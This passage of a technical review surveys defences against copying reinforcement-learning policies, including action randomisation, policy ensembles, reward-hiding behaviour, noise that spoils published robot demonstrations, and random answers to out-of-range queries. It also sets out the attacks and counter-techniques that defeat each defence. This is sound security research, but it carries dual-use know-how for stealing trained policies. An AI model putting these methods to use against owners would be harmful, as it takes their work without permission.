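If k other actions qualify, the best action is the most common when δ is above 1/(k + 1) and the least common when δ is below it. When δ equals 1/(k + 1), all the permitted actions are equally common, so an observer can't tell from the counts which is best. The 2019 sketch makes them equally common in every state because it gives every listed action the same chance, while the 2021 rule does so only in states where δ equals 1/(k + 1). The 2019 sketch therefore hides the agent's preference better, but it loses 0.13 of reward per step in the worked state, compared with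 0.06 under the 2021 rule.

Piazza and Behzadan's own estimate of the attacker's budget is more optimistic. They assume that an attacker can return to a state and resample until the best action appears, which takes 1/δ attempts on average, or about 1.4 with δ = 0.7 and 5 with δ = 0.2. This leaves out the work of recognising the best action. They also calculate how long an attacker would need to collect almost every possible sequence of best and second-best choices over an episode of T steps. There are 2^T such sequences, an enormous number for any realistic episode. But a copier doesn't need to see them all, because it only has to learn what the policy does in each state, and the same states can occur in many different sequences.

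### Tests on Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders

Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP on CartPole and two Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders. The victims were policies trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. Piazza and Behzadan used DQfD to train some copies on recordings of the randomised policy and control copies on recordings of the original. They then compared the copies' scores during training and over ten episodes afterwards.

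The copies of the randomised policy generally scored below the controls early in training. This lag would be expected from DQfD's design, because its imitation loss trains the network towards conflicting actions when the recordings are inconsistent. Once the copy plays for itself, however, it can learn from the rewards which actions are better. An attacker who has the environment can overcome the lag by training for longer, which takes more computing time but no further access to the victim.

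The paper's appendix counts how often the defended policy departed from its best action. For CartPole, the printed settings are probably in the wrong order. The Q-diff row gives δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, but it also lists 1,979 attempted departures in 2,000 steps, which fits δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.7. On that reading, the policy chose the push it rated worse in 1,345 of the 2,000 steps and still kept the pole up throughout all ten episodes. The owner therefore lost no reward, but a copy that imitated those pushes perfectly would also have earned full reward.

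In Space Invaders with δ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.02, the agent found a qualifying action in 10,281 of 10,358 attempts, so near-ties between actions are very common there. In Breakout, ten episodes lasted 51,686 steps in total with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, but only 8,450 with the looser setting of δ = 0 and ρ = 0.1. Breakout episodes end when the player runs out of lives, so the looser setting probably did the defended policy serious harm, although step counts do not measure score directly and the appendix gives no count for the undefended policy. A copy trained on recordings of a weakened policy would start at a disadvantage even if the randomisation did not otherwise hinder copying.

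The tests leave out most of the attackers that matter. Piazza and Behzadan argue that CRoP affects behaviour cloning the way deliberately mislabelled data affects a classifier, and that GAIL would penalise a copy for improving on its recordings, but they tested neither method. They also don't report fidelity, test an attacker who knows the rule, or show how the results change with the number of recordings, although one of the defence's stated aims was to increase that number.

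### Why the limit also protects the copier

A copy that reproduces the randomised policy exactly earns the same return. In the worked state with δ = 0.7, both the copy and the victim lose 0.06 per step compared with the original policy. A copier who counts actions and always plays the most common one loses nothing, and so outperforms the randomised policy.

Even a copy that observes the state only once and always repeats the action it observed does well. It has a 70% chance of repeating the best action and a 15% chance of repeating each of the others, so its average loss is again 0.06. At worst, it repeats the third action and loses 0.3 on every visit, which is still within ρ. If the Q-values are right, a copy that plays only permitted actions loses less than Nρ over the whole episode.

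Raising ρ doesn't help, because the owner loses reward before the copier does. If ρ were large enough to allow the fourth action, the agent would play each of the three inferior actions 10% of the time and lose 0.24 per step, while a copier who counts actions would still lose nothing. Lowering δ to 0.2 does fool a copier who follows the majority. That copier then loses about 0.2 per step on average, but the owner loses 0.16.

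Randomising actions therefore can't cap the copy's return low enough to be useful to the owner, but it can increase the amount of data a copier needs to make a good copy. A stronger defence needs randomness that a copier can't remove by averaging, such as the hidden choice of policy in the ensembles that Zhan and colleagues proposed.

### How much more a copier has to watch

A copied policy loses the most reward where the recordings give it no guidance and it takes actions the victim never would. CRoP's usefulness depends on how many more recordings a copier needs to avoid this when the victim randomises its actions. Theoretical work on imitation learning in general gives different answers depending on the size of the problem.

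Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks with a finite number of states, S. If the demonstrator always plays the same action in the same state, a behaviour clone trained on n episodes of N steps has an expected loss of at most about SN²/n. If the demonstrator randomises its actions, the clone can play each action as often as it appears in the recordings, and the upper bound rises only to about SN² log(n)/n. With 1,000 episodes, the bound is about seven times higher, though the actual increase in loss may be smaller.

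The penalty is small for the same reason that the careless copier did well. A copy's errors in estimating the action frequencies shift it towards better actions as well as worse ones, so they cancel on average. Only states missing from the recordings cause an average loss.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dealt with policies of any kind, including neural networks. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, their limits on the copy's loss are:

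consistent demonstrator: R · log|Π| / n

random demonstrator: √( σ² · log|Π| / n ) + R · log|Π| / n

R is the largest possible return, and |Π| is the number of policies that the copier's network could represent, which must include the demonstrator's. The new term contains σ², which measures how much the actions played differ in value. It is the sum, over an episode, of the squared gap between the Q-value of the action played and the policy's average Q-value in that state. To halve the loss, a copier needs twice as many recordings if the demonstrator is consistent, but up to four times as many if it acts randomly.

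Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this slower improvement in general, even one that queries the demonstrator during training. They explain that this is consistent with the earlier result because Rajaraman and colleagues averaged over many possible sets of recordings, whereas their own proof concerns the loss a copier can suffer from a single set. An attacker who trains copies on several sets and keeps the best copy can benefit from lucky sets.

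The limit on lost reward again reduces what CRoP gains from this, because CRoP permits only actions with similar Q-values, which keeps σ² small. In the worked state with δ = 0.7, the average squared gap is 0.0114, which gives σ² = 5.7 over 500 such steps. The new term becomes the larger of the two only when the copy's loss has fallen to about σ²/R, or 0.011 points if the largest return is 500. By then the copy is already good enough for any thief. The proof that the slower improvement is unavoidable also assumes far more variation, with σ² between N and N², or at least 500 here.

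These worst-case limits leave out constants, so they can't be used to predict the number of recordings needed to copy a particular network. They do suggest that the noise mainly increases the number needed by a copier who wants near-perfect returns. To greatly increase the number needed for a copy of ordinary standard, the noise would have to include actions with very different values, which the rule excludes.

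For copiers who use methods like GAIL, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also finds that the required recordings grow with the square of the desired accuracy when there is randomness, and in proportion to it when there is none, although the relevant randomness differs from that in behaviour cloning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtained the proportional rate even for random demonstrators by adding penalties to both the learned reward and the policy. Their result measures success on the penalised objective, so it doesn't contradict the squared rate for plain return. There is also direct evidence that randomness in the victim's actions doesn't greatly hinder copying, since GAIL copies closely matched Chen and colleagues' PPO policies, which sample their actions.

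### Recovering the policy underneath

Some copiers want the original policy rather than the randomised version. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a demonstrator whose actions come from a good policy most of the time and from a source of noise the rest of the time. CRoP fits this description, with the noise determining the action a fraction 1 − δ of the time.

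If a copier only has recordings, the number needed to match the clean policy can provably grow exponentially with the length of the episode. With δ = 0.7 and 500 steps, it grows by a factor of more than 10⁷⁷. A recording follows the clean policy to the end only if no action is replaced by a random one, and in the worst tasks a single random action hides everything the clean policy would have done later. A copier who can query the noisy demonstrator for its actions in states the copy reaches avoids this problem, and the number of episodes needed then grows at most with the square of their length.

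The exponential requirement gives CRoP only limited support, because it applies to matching the clean policy in the least favourable tasks. A thief who is content with the randomised policy's return does not face it. Sriraman and colleagues tested the kind of task where it matters. They trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, one step at a time, from a demonstrator that had a 20% chance of error at each step and produced only noise after its first error. Models trained on recordings learned nothing, as did models that queried the demonstrator about answers they had sampled at random. Only models that queried it about their own most likely answers reached perfect accuracy. CRoP avoids actions that ruin the rest of an episode, so its recordings should remain informative after a random action.

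A querying copier that does not know the amount or type of noise can still recover a consistent clean policy if the noise is not too concentrated on one action. Specifically, the noise rate multiplied by one plus the largest share of the noise falling on a single action must be less than 1. In the worked state that share is one half, so the product is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 with δ = 0.7, which meets the condition, and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 with δ = 0.2, which does not. The guarantee fails exactly when the best action stops being the most common. An attacker who knows the CRoP rule has more information and may not need the guarantee.

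Human demonstrations are often noisy too, so methods for learning from noisy actions already exist. According to *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), one of them, Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations, assumes the majority behaviour is correct and gives it more weight. In the worked state, that assumption is right with δ = 0.7 and wrong with δ = 0.2. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) adapts methods for training classifiers on mislabelled data, and gives conditions under which a learner can recover the clean policy. Some corrections for mislabelled data require the noise rate, which an attacker could estimate from repeated queries. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead tries to infer what an imperfect demonstrator intended.

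An operator can also train a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) starts with an ordinary behaviour clone and runs it with increasing amounts of random action. It ranks the noisier runs as worse, learns a reward function from that ranking, and trains a new policy on the learned reward. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on CRoP, but its noise should be among the easier kinds to remove, since each random choice is independent of the last.

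Random actions can even help a copier, because they take the victim into some of the unfamiliar states where a behaviour clone would otherwise drift. DART, a method Sriraman and colleagues mention, adds noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. A CRoP policy produces such recordings without the copier having to add noise, although they don't show which actions were random.

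Training on such recordings limits how accurate a copy can be in continuous control, where actions are real numbers such as joint torques. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives an example in which a copy matches the demonstrator perfectly on noisy recordings but drifts from the demonstrator's noise-free behaviour. Adding more recordings doesn't correct this drift, but it is proportional to the variance of the noise, so an owner who keeps the noise small also keeps the copy's error small.

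### Transfer attacks on a randomised policy

No published test appears to have measured what CRoP does to transfer attacks. Piazza and Behzadan compared only the copies' returns.

CRoP may give some protection against transferred FGSM attacks, which work best when the surrogate switches between actions in the same places as the victim. In CartPole, the two pushes have similar Q-values near a switching point, so both are usually within the limit on lost reward. Without CRoP, the agent always pushes left on one side of the point and right on the other. With δ = 0.7, it pushes left 70% of the time on one side and 30% on the other, so a copier needs more observations to find the point. With δ = 0.5, it pushes left half the time on both sides, so the recorded actions no longer show where the point is.

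But CRoP randomises in the states where a wrong action loses the least reward. An attacker who wants to do much damage needs states where one action is far worse than another, and CRoP makes them easier to find. When the pole is about to tip too far, no second action comes within ρ of the best, so the agent stops randomising. An observer can recognise a critical state by the agent's consistency there, and the actions it never takes there are the harmful ones. An ordinary DQN doesn't reveal critical states or harmful actions in this way, because it always takes the same action in a given state.

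Behzadan and Hsu's timed attack needs this information. The attack stayed effective even when a shorter recording almost eliminated successful FGSM transfers, so a defence that only blurs the switching points might not weaken it much. CRoP's limit on lost reward also fails during an attack, because the agent calculates its Q-values from the perturbed observation. An action that appears within ρ of the best may be disastrous in the real state.

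In the closest experiment, Fan and colleagues corrupted the attacker's recordings rather than randomising the victim's actions. They added noise to the observations or actions in the 20 recorded episodes, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with those of a random policy, then retrained the attacker's networks and attacked the original victim. In the task where a drone flies in a circle, the safety cost fell in 14 of 15 tests, to between 15% and 70% of its previous level. In the equivalent car task, it ranged from 71% to 125% of that level.

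In the drone corridor task, spoiling the recordings made the attack stronger at the two smaller perturbation sizes, where the original attack had done no better than random noise. It raised the safety cost by a factor of 2.4 to 25. The spoiled recordings also increased the errors of the surrogate and of the network that predicts the next observation, by up to a hundredfold, so a much less accurate surrogate doesn't guarantee a weaker attack. CRoP might have a different effect, since its noise is limited by Q-value and also changes the victim's behaviour. An owner can test this by training surrogates on recordings made with and without CRoP, then running both the FGSM and the timed attack on the defended policy.

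## Behaviour and demonstrations designed to mislead a copier

The random choices in Piazza and Behzadan's CRoP are independent from one step to the next, so a copier can average them out. In 2020, Zhan and colleagues proposed Adversarial Policy Ensembles, which make one random choice per episode instead. The owner trains several policies that all do the task well and, at the start of each episode, secretly picks one at random to use throughout. A copier who pools the recordings without knowing which policy produced each one learns a blend of the policies, and the owner trains them so that this blend performs badly.

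For example, suppose a vehicle has to get round a boulder. One policy steers 30 degrees left and another steers 30 degrees right. A network trained on recordings of both to minimise squared error outputs the average, which steers the vehicle straight into the boulder.

### Training the ensemble against an imagined copy

The ensemble trains on this objective:

maximise Σ_c p(c) · J(π_c) − β · J(π_o)

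where π_o(a|s) = Σ_c p(c|s) · π_c(a|s)

J is the expected return, p(c) is the chance that the owner picks policy c, and π_o is the copy that the owner expects. p(c|s) is the share of recorded visits to state s that come from policy c. With unlimited recordings, behaviour cloning that uses only the current state learns exactly π_o. The weight β sets how much of the ensemble's return the owner will give up to harm the copy.

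Each round of training uses two sets of episodes. In the first, the program picks a policy from the ensemble for each episode and runs it. In the second, it runs π_o, the policy a copier would build. The update makes actions that led to high returns in the first set more likely and, with weight β, makes actions that led to high returns in the second set less likely. The owner doesn't have to train a copier, because π_o can be derived from the ensemble's policies.

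Zhan and colleagues tested this on a 10×10 grid, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better. The ensemble averaged −16.24 and the copy −44.27. When the ensembles had no penalty on the copy's return, their copies did as well as they did, so having several policies is not enough to make a copy perform worse.

The protected ensemble earns about 7 points less per episode than an optimal policy, which earns about −9 in the same grid. In return, the copy earns 28 points less than the ensemble. If an ordinary ensemble and its copy would both earn −9, the protected ensemble scores higher on the objective only when β is above about 0.2. The owner also has to train several policies and check that each one is safe.

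Because these returns are negative, the plain return ratio is misleading. It comes to 2.7, as if the copy had far outperformed the victim.

### When a blend performs as well as the ensemble

The vehicle hits the boulder because the copier learned a single average action. If the copier learns a probability for each action, the vehicle steers left half the time and right half the time, and avoids the boulder either way. Behaviour cloning normally learns probabilities when actions are discrete, as in most grid tasks, so there the ensemble has to harm the copy in some other way.

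For example, a corridor might run around a block, with the goal ten steps from the start in either direction. One policy always walks clockwise and the other always walks anticlockwise. A copy trained on recordings of both policies would still reach the goal in ten steps, because the recordings show both directions only at the start. After the first step, they show only the policy that walks on that side. The copy would take 100 steps on average if it instead chose between the two directions with equal probability at every step.

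The same holds whenever every episode runs until the task is finished and the copier has unlimited recordings. π_o then visits each state and takes each action there as often, on average, as the ensemble does, so the two have the same average return. Ho and Ermon's derivation of GAIL uses the discounted version of this result.

A gap as wide as the one in the grid must therefore have a cause outside these conditions. A time limit is one possible cause. If a policy occasionally wanders until time runs out, those long episodes fill the recordings with wandering, and the copy learns too much of it. Too few recordings or too small a network could also weaken the copy. A gap would also appear if the owner's program weighted every policy equally instead of by p(c|s) when calculating π_o, but this would not affect a real copier, because real recordings contain the right proportions. An owner who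 wants to rely on an ensemble should therefore train real clones on its recordings and check that the gap remains with more data and longer episodes.

### Copiers who remember the episode

Zhan and colleagues found that their own defence loses most of its protection against a copier with memory, which can work out which policy is acting. In the corridor, suppose one policy steps clockwise 95% of the time and the other 5%. One clockwise step makes the first policy 19 times as likely as the second, and two in a row make it 361 times as likely.

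A perfect copy with memory chooses each action with the same probability as in the recordings, given everything that has happened so far in the episode. It therefore produces the same episodes as the ensemble, equally often, and earns the same return. Many copiers have some memory by default, because Atari policies usually take the last four frames as input and those frames often show which way something is moving.

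Researchers have studied the same structure for reasons unrelated to theft. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) considers an expert who knows a hidden fact that stays fixed within each recording, and gives the imitator a policy that depends on the whole history. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that such imitators can fail badly. In one test, only one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which, while the imitator gets only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, a behaviour clone with memory picked a lever at random and pulled it for the rest of the episode, so it was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. It had learned from the recordings that past pulls show what the expert knows, so it treated its own first guess as if the expert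 had made it.

This mistake, called latching, would not harm a copier of the ensemble. A copy that happens to step clockwise first, infers that the clockwise policy is acting, and continues clockwise will still reach the goal. Every policy in the ensemble is good, so it doesn't matter which one the copy latches onto. Hidden information protects a policy better when it determines which action is right, as it might if a robot had a sensor that the copier couldn't see. Even then, Swamy and colleagues found that imitators that practised in the environment could identify the hidden fact from the history, provided that the history revealed it and they could recover from early mistakes.

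In Swamy and colleagues' simulated control tasks with a hidden fact, behaviour clones with access to the history performed worse than those without it. But a copier of the ensemble may not need a network with memory, because recordings usually come divided into episodes and each episode contains only one policy. The copier can group similar episodes and clone one group, or clone a single long episode. With four equally common policies, this would take about four times as many recordings as copying one policy.

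Switching policies during an episode would make them harder to identify, but it would also make the agent behave more like the blend, π_o. If the agent drew a policy from p(c|s) at every step, it would be running π_o and would earn the same reward as the copy. Switching every few steps would be a compromise, but Zhan and colleagues' results can't show how well it would work.

Zhan and colleagues also excluded copiers who can practise in the environment. A GAIL copy that matches the ensemble's behaviour earns the ensemble's return, even if the recordings would mislead a behaviour clone, and a DQfD copy can earn more. An ensemble therefore offers little protection against an operator with time to train. A querier could also defeat it if one policy were chosen for each session and answered every query in it.

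Nobody appears to have published a test of these ensembles on a larger task, or measured whether they reduce transfer attacks. The ensembles are most likely to stop an observer who pools every recording, looks only at the current state and never tries out the copy. This benefit is narrow, given that the policy lost 7 points per episode in the grid.

### Hiding what the agent wants

Some copiers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which they infer the agent's reward function from the recordings and then train their own policy to maximise it. This method needs an environment or a model of one, so it belongs to the group that Zhan and colleagues left out. Several researchers have designed behaviour to mislead it.

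In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the agent deliberately makes slightly worse choices so that an observer reconstructs its strategy poorly. The paper's example is a radar trying to hide its strategy from the target it is tracking. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) constructs an "anti-reward", a second reward function whose best policy differs as much as possible from the best policy for the real one. The agent can use it to steer away from behaviour that would reveal its goal. Because the anti-reward is based on behaviour, the owner doesn't have to guess which inference method the observer will use.

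*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how an agent can lead an observer to infer any wrong reward function, a particular wrong one, or one that leaves the observer unsure which of two goals the agent has. For each deception, the paper proves a limit on how much return the agent loses. The limit depends on a setting that the owner chooses.

All three methods hide the goal but leave the actions visible. A behaviour clone that accurately copies the deceptive agent earns the same return without learning the goal. As with CRoP, any guarantee that the owner loses little also applies to an accurate clone. These methods suit an owner who wants to keep a purpose secret, such as the location a patrol is protecting, more than one who wants to prevent a working copy.

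### Published recordings that spoil training

An owner who publishes recordings has more control over what a copier sees, because the recordings can differ from what the agent saw. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (November 2026) uses this to protect robot demonstrations. It introduces MUTE, which adds faint noise to the camera images so that models trained on them fail. MUTE does not protect a running policy, because a copier can get clean images by buying the robot and recording it with their own camera, or can query the policy with their own images.

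MUTE is for owners who want to publish demonstrations as a benchmark without letting others train new policies on them. Other researchers can still test finished policies by comparing their predicted actions with the recorded ones. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. MUTE changes each colour value in an image by at most 4 out of 255 and leaves the instructions, the robot's joint readings and the recorded actions unchanged.

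The noise works because it contains the answer. It encodes the action that the robot took next, so a network in training can learn to read the noise instead of the scene. A small linear model from the paper shows why a network would do this. The network predicts an action y from two clues, each equal to y plus random error. The scene provides the clue with error variance σ₁², and the added noise provides the one with σ₂². The best weight for the scene is:

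β₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²)

If y has variance 1, σ₁² is 0.1 and σ₂² is 0.01, the scene gets a weight of 0.09 and the noise 0.90. On clean images, which lack the noise, the mean squared error is 0.83, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on clean images. If the noise encodes the action perfectly, the scene gets a weight of zero.

MUTE chooses the noise in four steps:

1. It compresses the robot's next 50 actions into 24 numbers. These keep the current action exactly and summarise the part of the later motion that the current action doesn't predict.
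2. It assigns each number a pattern the size of a small image tile, 16 by 16 pixels in the main tests. It picks patterns to which widely used image networks respond strongly, so that a new model learns them easily, but to which finished policies respond weakly. The 24 numbers set the strength of each pattern.
3. It places the combined pattern on the half of the tiles in each image that affect the finished policies least.
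4. It tests finished policies on 2,048 of the altered images. If their error changes by more than 2%, or their predictions move by more than a set amount, the owner adjusts the noise and tries again.

The third step relies on finished policies responding to only a few parts of an image. In one example, a quarter of the tiles accounted for 93% of a finished policy's response, but only 67% of a general image network's. Covering every tile strengthened the protection but raised the finished policy's error by 15%, which would have spoiled the benchmark. Altering about 53,000 frames takes a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

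### How well the altered recordings work

In the main tests, the researchers trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on clean and altered recordings of simulated tasks, then measured how often it completed the tasks with clean images. The last column gives the lowest success rate across random noise and four older methods that the researchers adapted from image classification.

| Task set | Clean recordings | MUTE | Best of the other methods |
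|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 7.0% | 56.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 0.4% | 27.5% |
| Meta-World | 62.6% | 33.4% | 46.9% |
| RoboTwin | 78.4% | 17.0% | 57.3% |

A model trained on altered recordings can seem accurate until someone runs it. On LIBERO-Spatial, such a model had a prediction error of 0.013 on altered images and 0.742 on clean ones. A thief who tested the copy only on held-out parts of the same recordings would probably not notice the problem.

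The protection also failed in some cases that the averages don't show. Eight of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks had a success rate of zero, but one stayed at 62%. OpenVLA, a different model not used to design the noise, still completed 26% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks after training on the altered recordings, compared with 73% after clean training.

The experiments also included a model called π₀, trained for a real two-armed robot. After training on clean recordings, it handed over a cup in 90% of trials and washed a dish in 60%. After training on altered recordings, it failed every trial of both tasks.

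Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. Random noise of up to 8 out of 255 left success on LIBERO-Spatial at 73.8%, while noise half that size appeared to reduce it to 56.3%. Weaker noise is unlikely to do more harm, so gaps of 15 or 20 points may be due to chance. The drop from 74% to 7% is far larger than those gaps, but the advantage over the best older method on Meta-World is not, so it may also be due to chance.

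### Removing the noise

A thief who suspects that recordings carry such noise can process the images before training. The researchers tried four simple operations on LIBERO-Spatial, and tested one of them on a second version of MUTE that varies only brightness and uses coarser patterns:

| Operation before training | Success with standard MUTE | Success with brightness-only MUTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.2% |
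| Random image changes during training | 10.2% | Not tested |
| Slight blur | 12.2% | Not tested |
| Conversion to greyscale | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Reduction to 3-bit colour | 30.4% | Not tested |

Greyscale conversion removes only the colour part of the noise, so it does nothing against the brightness-only version. Reducing an image to 3-bit colour leaves eight levels per colour channel, each 32 steps wide, so rounding usually removes a change of up to 4 steps. This reduction was the most effective of the four methods and is the obvious one to try on the brightness-only version, but it reached 30%, well short of the 74% that clean recordings give.

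Thieves have stronger tools, which researchers have developed on image classifiers. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) divides them into simple image processing, changes to training, and generative models that remove the noise. It finds that simple image processing works well against some protections and poorly against others. One of the changes to training is adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small changes to its input and so might make it ignore the noise.

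Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, search automatically for the best image processing to use against the noise hidden in protected images. They train a network on the protected images until it relies on the noise, then look for combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise its error the most, since those are likely to destroy the noise. On one protected set of small photographs, a new network trained with these operations classified 80% of clean images correctly, compared with 77% for random combinations. The random combinations did better than the learned ones against two other protections. Such a search can use fewer operations on robot data, because shearing or shifting an image moves the objects in it while the recorded action stays the same.

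Starting from a model pretrained on images also weakens many protections. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six older protections on a standard set of photographs in ten classes. A pretrained network reached 84% accuracy after training on clean images and between 23% and 83% after training on protected ones. The paper's own method, which adds noise that pushes the network towards wrong labels, reduced accuracy to 14%. MUTE already faces this difficulty, because its tests used pretrained models and its patterns target pretrained image networks.

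The most serious gap in MUTE's tests is the assumption that the thief has no other demonstrations. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on protected images by a thief who has a few clean images and can run the protection tool. The thief passes the clean images through the tool, trains a generative model on the before-and-after pairs to reverse the change, and applies the model to the rest of the protected set. This could bring a classifier's accuracy back to roughly its level without protection.

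Nobody appears to have tried this on robot demonstrations. An owner can make it harder by keeping the altering program private, but a thief who obtained clean and altered versions of the same recording would already have the pairs. Altering therefore can't protect recordings that the owner has already published in clean form, and releasing a clean sample alongside the altered set would be a mistake.

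Keeping the alteration itself secret is harder to justify. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* warns that developers who unknowingly train on altered recordings could deploy robots that endanger people, and asks owners to label such recordings. A thief who reads the label will know to look for the noise, so the protection has to work even against someone who knows it is there.

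## Random answers to queries outside the working range

A thief with no recordings can still copy a policy that answers queries, such as one that controls customers' machines over the internet, but first has to work out which states are realistic. This is harder than finding valid inputs for an image classifier, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, because a controller's inputs might be a joint angle, a motor speed and a temperature, in an unknown order and unknown units.

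Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, showed that an attacker can estimate which states are realistic from the victim's answers alone. They also proposed a defence in which the owner returns a random action for any state outside the range seen in training. This stopped their attack, but an attacker who knows about the defence can probably get round it with little effort.

### How the attack finds realistic states

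The attacker's guess consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each input, initially 0 and 1. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw at least 100,000 states from the guess and ask the victim for its action in each.
2. Train a clone on the answers.
3. Train a discriminator, much like GAIL's, to tell the victim's actions from the clone's in the same states.
4. Recalculate the mean and standard deviation of each input, giving more weight to states where the discriminator easily recognises the victim's action.

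The new mean in step 4 is:

μ′ = Σ r(s) · s / Σ r(s), where r(s) = −log R(s, a)

Here a is the victim's action in state s, and R is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the clone chose it. The weight r is large where the clone imitates the victim badly.

Moving queries towards states where the clone fails works because the victim is harder to imitate in realistic states. A controller makes fine corrections in those states that depend on many inputs at once. Far outside its working range, its outputs often stay constant at their upper or lower limits, which a clone can easily learn. Zhuang and colleagues discard answers at those limits before training the discriminator.

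They tested the idea with 600 guesses on each of three simulated robots, setting the guessed mean of each input up to four standard deviations from the true one. The further a guess was from the truth, the smaller the clone's error tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84. But every guess had the correct standard deviations, so the test doesn't show whether the rule holds for guesses that are too wide or too narrow.

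In each round, the attacker also trains a new clone on a fixed number of answers and records the clone's error. After the last round, the attacker returns to the guess that produced the largest error, uses one million reserved queries on it, and trains the final clone.

### How well the copies performed

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 inputs and three motors. With 5 million queries, the copy reached a return ratio of 97%. The best alternative with the same budget, cloning on states drawn from a fixed wide distribution, reached 70%. At 100 queries a second, collecting 5 million queries would take about 14 hours.

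Zhuang and colleagues also attacked policies for a simulated Panda robot arm, which they downloaded from a public repository. The table gives averages over five runs, with a million queries reserved for the final copy.

| Task | Inputs | Return ratio, 10 million queries | Return ratio, 50 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D, a two-legged robot | 17 | 97% | 97% |
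| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 17 | 40% | 64% |
| Panda, reaching | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Panda, picking up and placing | 25 | 70% | 41% |
| Panda, sliding an object | 24 | 3% | 21% |

Returns on the Panda tasks range from −50 to 0, so Zhuang and colleagues added 50 to both returns before taking their ratio. Reserving 3 million queries instead of 1 million raised the result for the pick-and-place task to 80% at the largest budget. In the sliding task, the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to reach its target, so most of the copy's training data may have shown the arm waiting.

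In the Panda tests, the usual starting guess happened to be close to the truth, so Zhuang and colleagues moved it three standard deviations away in every input. They kept the correct standard deviations, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The tests therefore show that the attack can correct a misplaced guess on a robot arm, but not that it can find the scale of each input there.

Copying the policy doesn't require a very accurate guess. These experiments measured the error in a guess by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect guess and was 4.5 for the displaced Panda guess. On Hopper, the divergence averaged 0.96 after 5 million queries, equivalent to being off by about 1.4 standard deviations in every input.

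Each attack on the three simulated robots took less than two hours on one graphics card, whereas training the victim policies had taken between 12 hours and two days. If queries are free, stealing a policy this way can save a competitor considerable work.

### Why the owner answers at random

The defence uses the smallest and largest values each input took during training, which the owner knows and the attacker doesn't. If any input in a query falls outside its range, the policy returns an action drawn uniformly from all possible actions. Otherwise it answers normally.

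Refusing to answer would be simpler, but it would reveal the limits. An attacker who had found one accepted state could raise one input until the policy refused, then repeatedly halve the interval between the accepted and refused values. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold. Hopper has 22 limits, two for each input, so roughly 220 queries would locate them all.

Random answers also mislead the attack's search, which treats states as realistic when the clone fails to imitate the policy there. Random actions are the hardest to imitate, so the clone fails in every state outside the working range, and the attacker takes those states to be realistic. If the attacker's whole guess lies outside the range, all its states look about equally promising and the search has no basis for choosing a direction.

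A query gets a true answer only if every input is within its limits, so even fairly good guesses rarely get one. Suppose each of Hopper's 11 inputs falls within its limits with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then all 11 do so in only 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, of queries, and the other 91% get random actions. Independence is a fair assumption because the attack draws each input separately.

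| Chance that each input is in range | True answers, 11 inputs | True answers, 17 inputs | True answers, 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 31% | 17% | 7% |
| 95% | 57% | 42% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | 84% | 78% |

The defence is therefore strongest against a poor guess and a policy with many inputs, and it weakens quickly as the guess improves. Its purpose is to stop the guess from improving, and in the tests it did. Zhuang and colleagues ran the attack with 50 million queries on the three simulated robots:

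| Task | Return ratio without defence | Return ratio with defence | Change in the guess's distance from the truth, without defence | The same change, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% | −83% | +6% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% | −83% | +7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% | −75% | +9% |

An untrained copy had return ratios of 6%, 3% and 0% on the same tasks, so the attacker gained almost nothing from 50 million queries. The undefended HalfCheetah figure is below the five-run average of 64%, so the defence may have prevented more theft there than the table shows. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test the defence on the Panda arm.

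### Asking the same question twice

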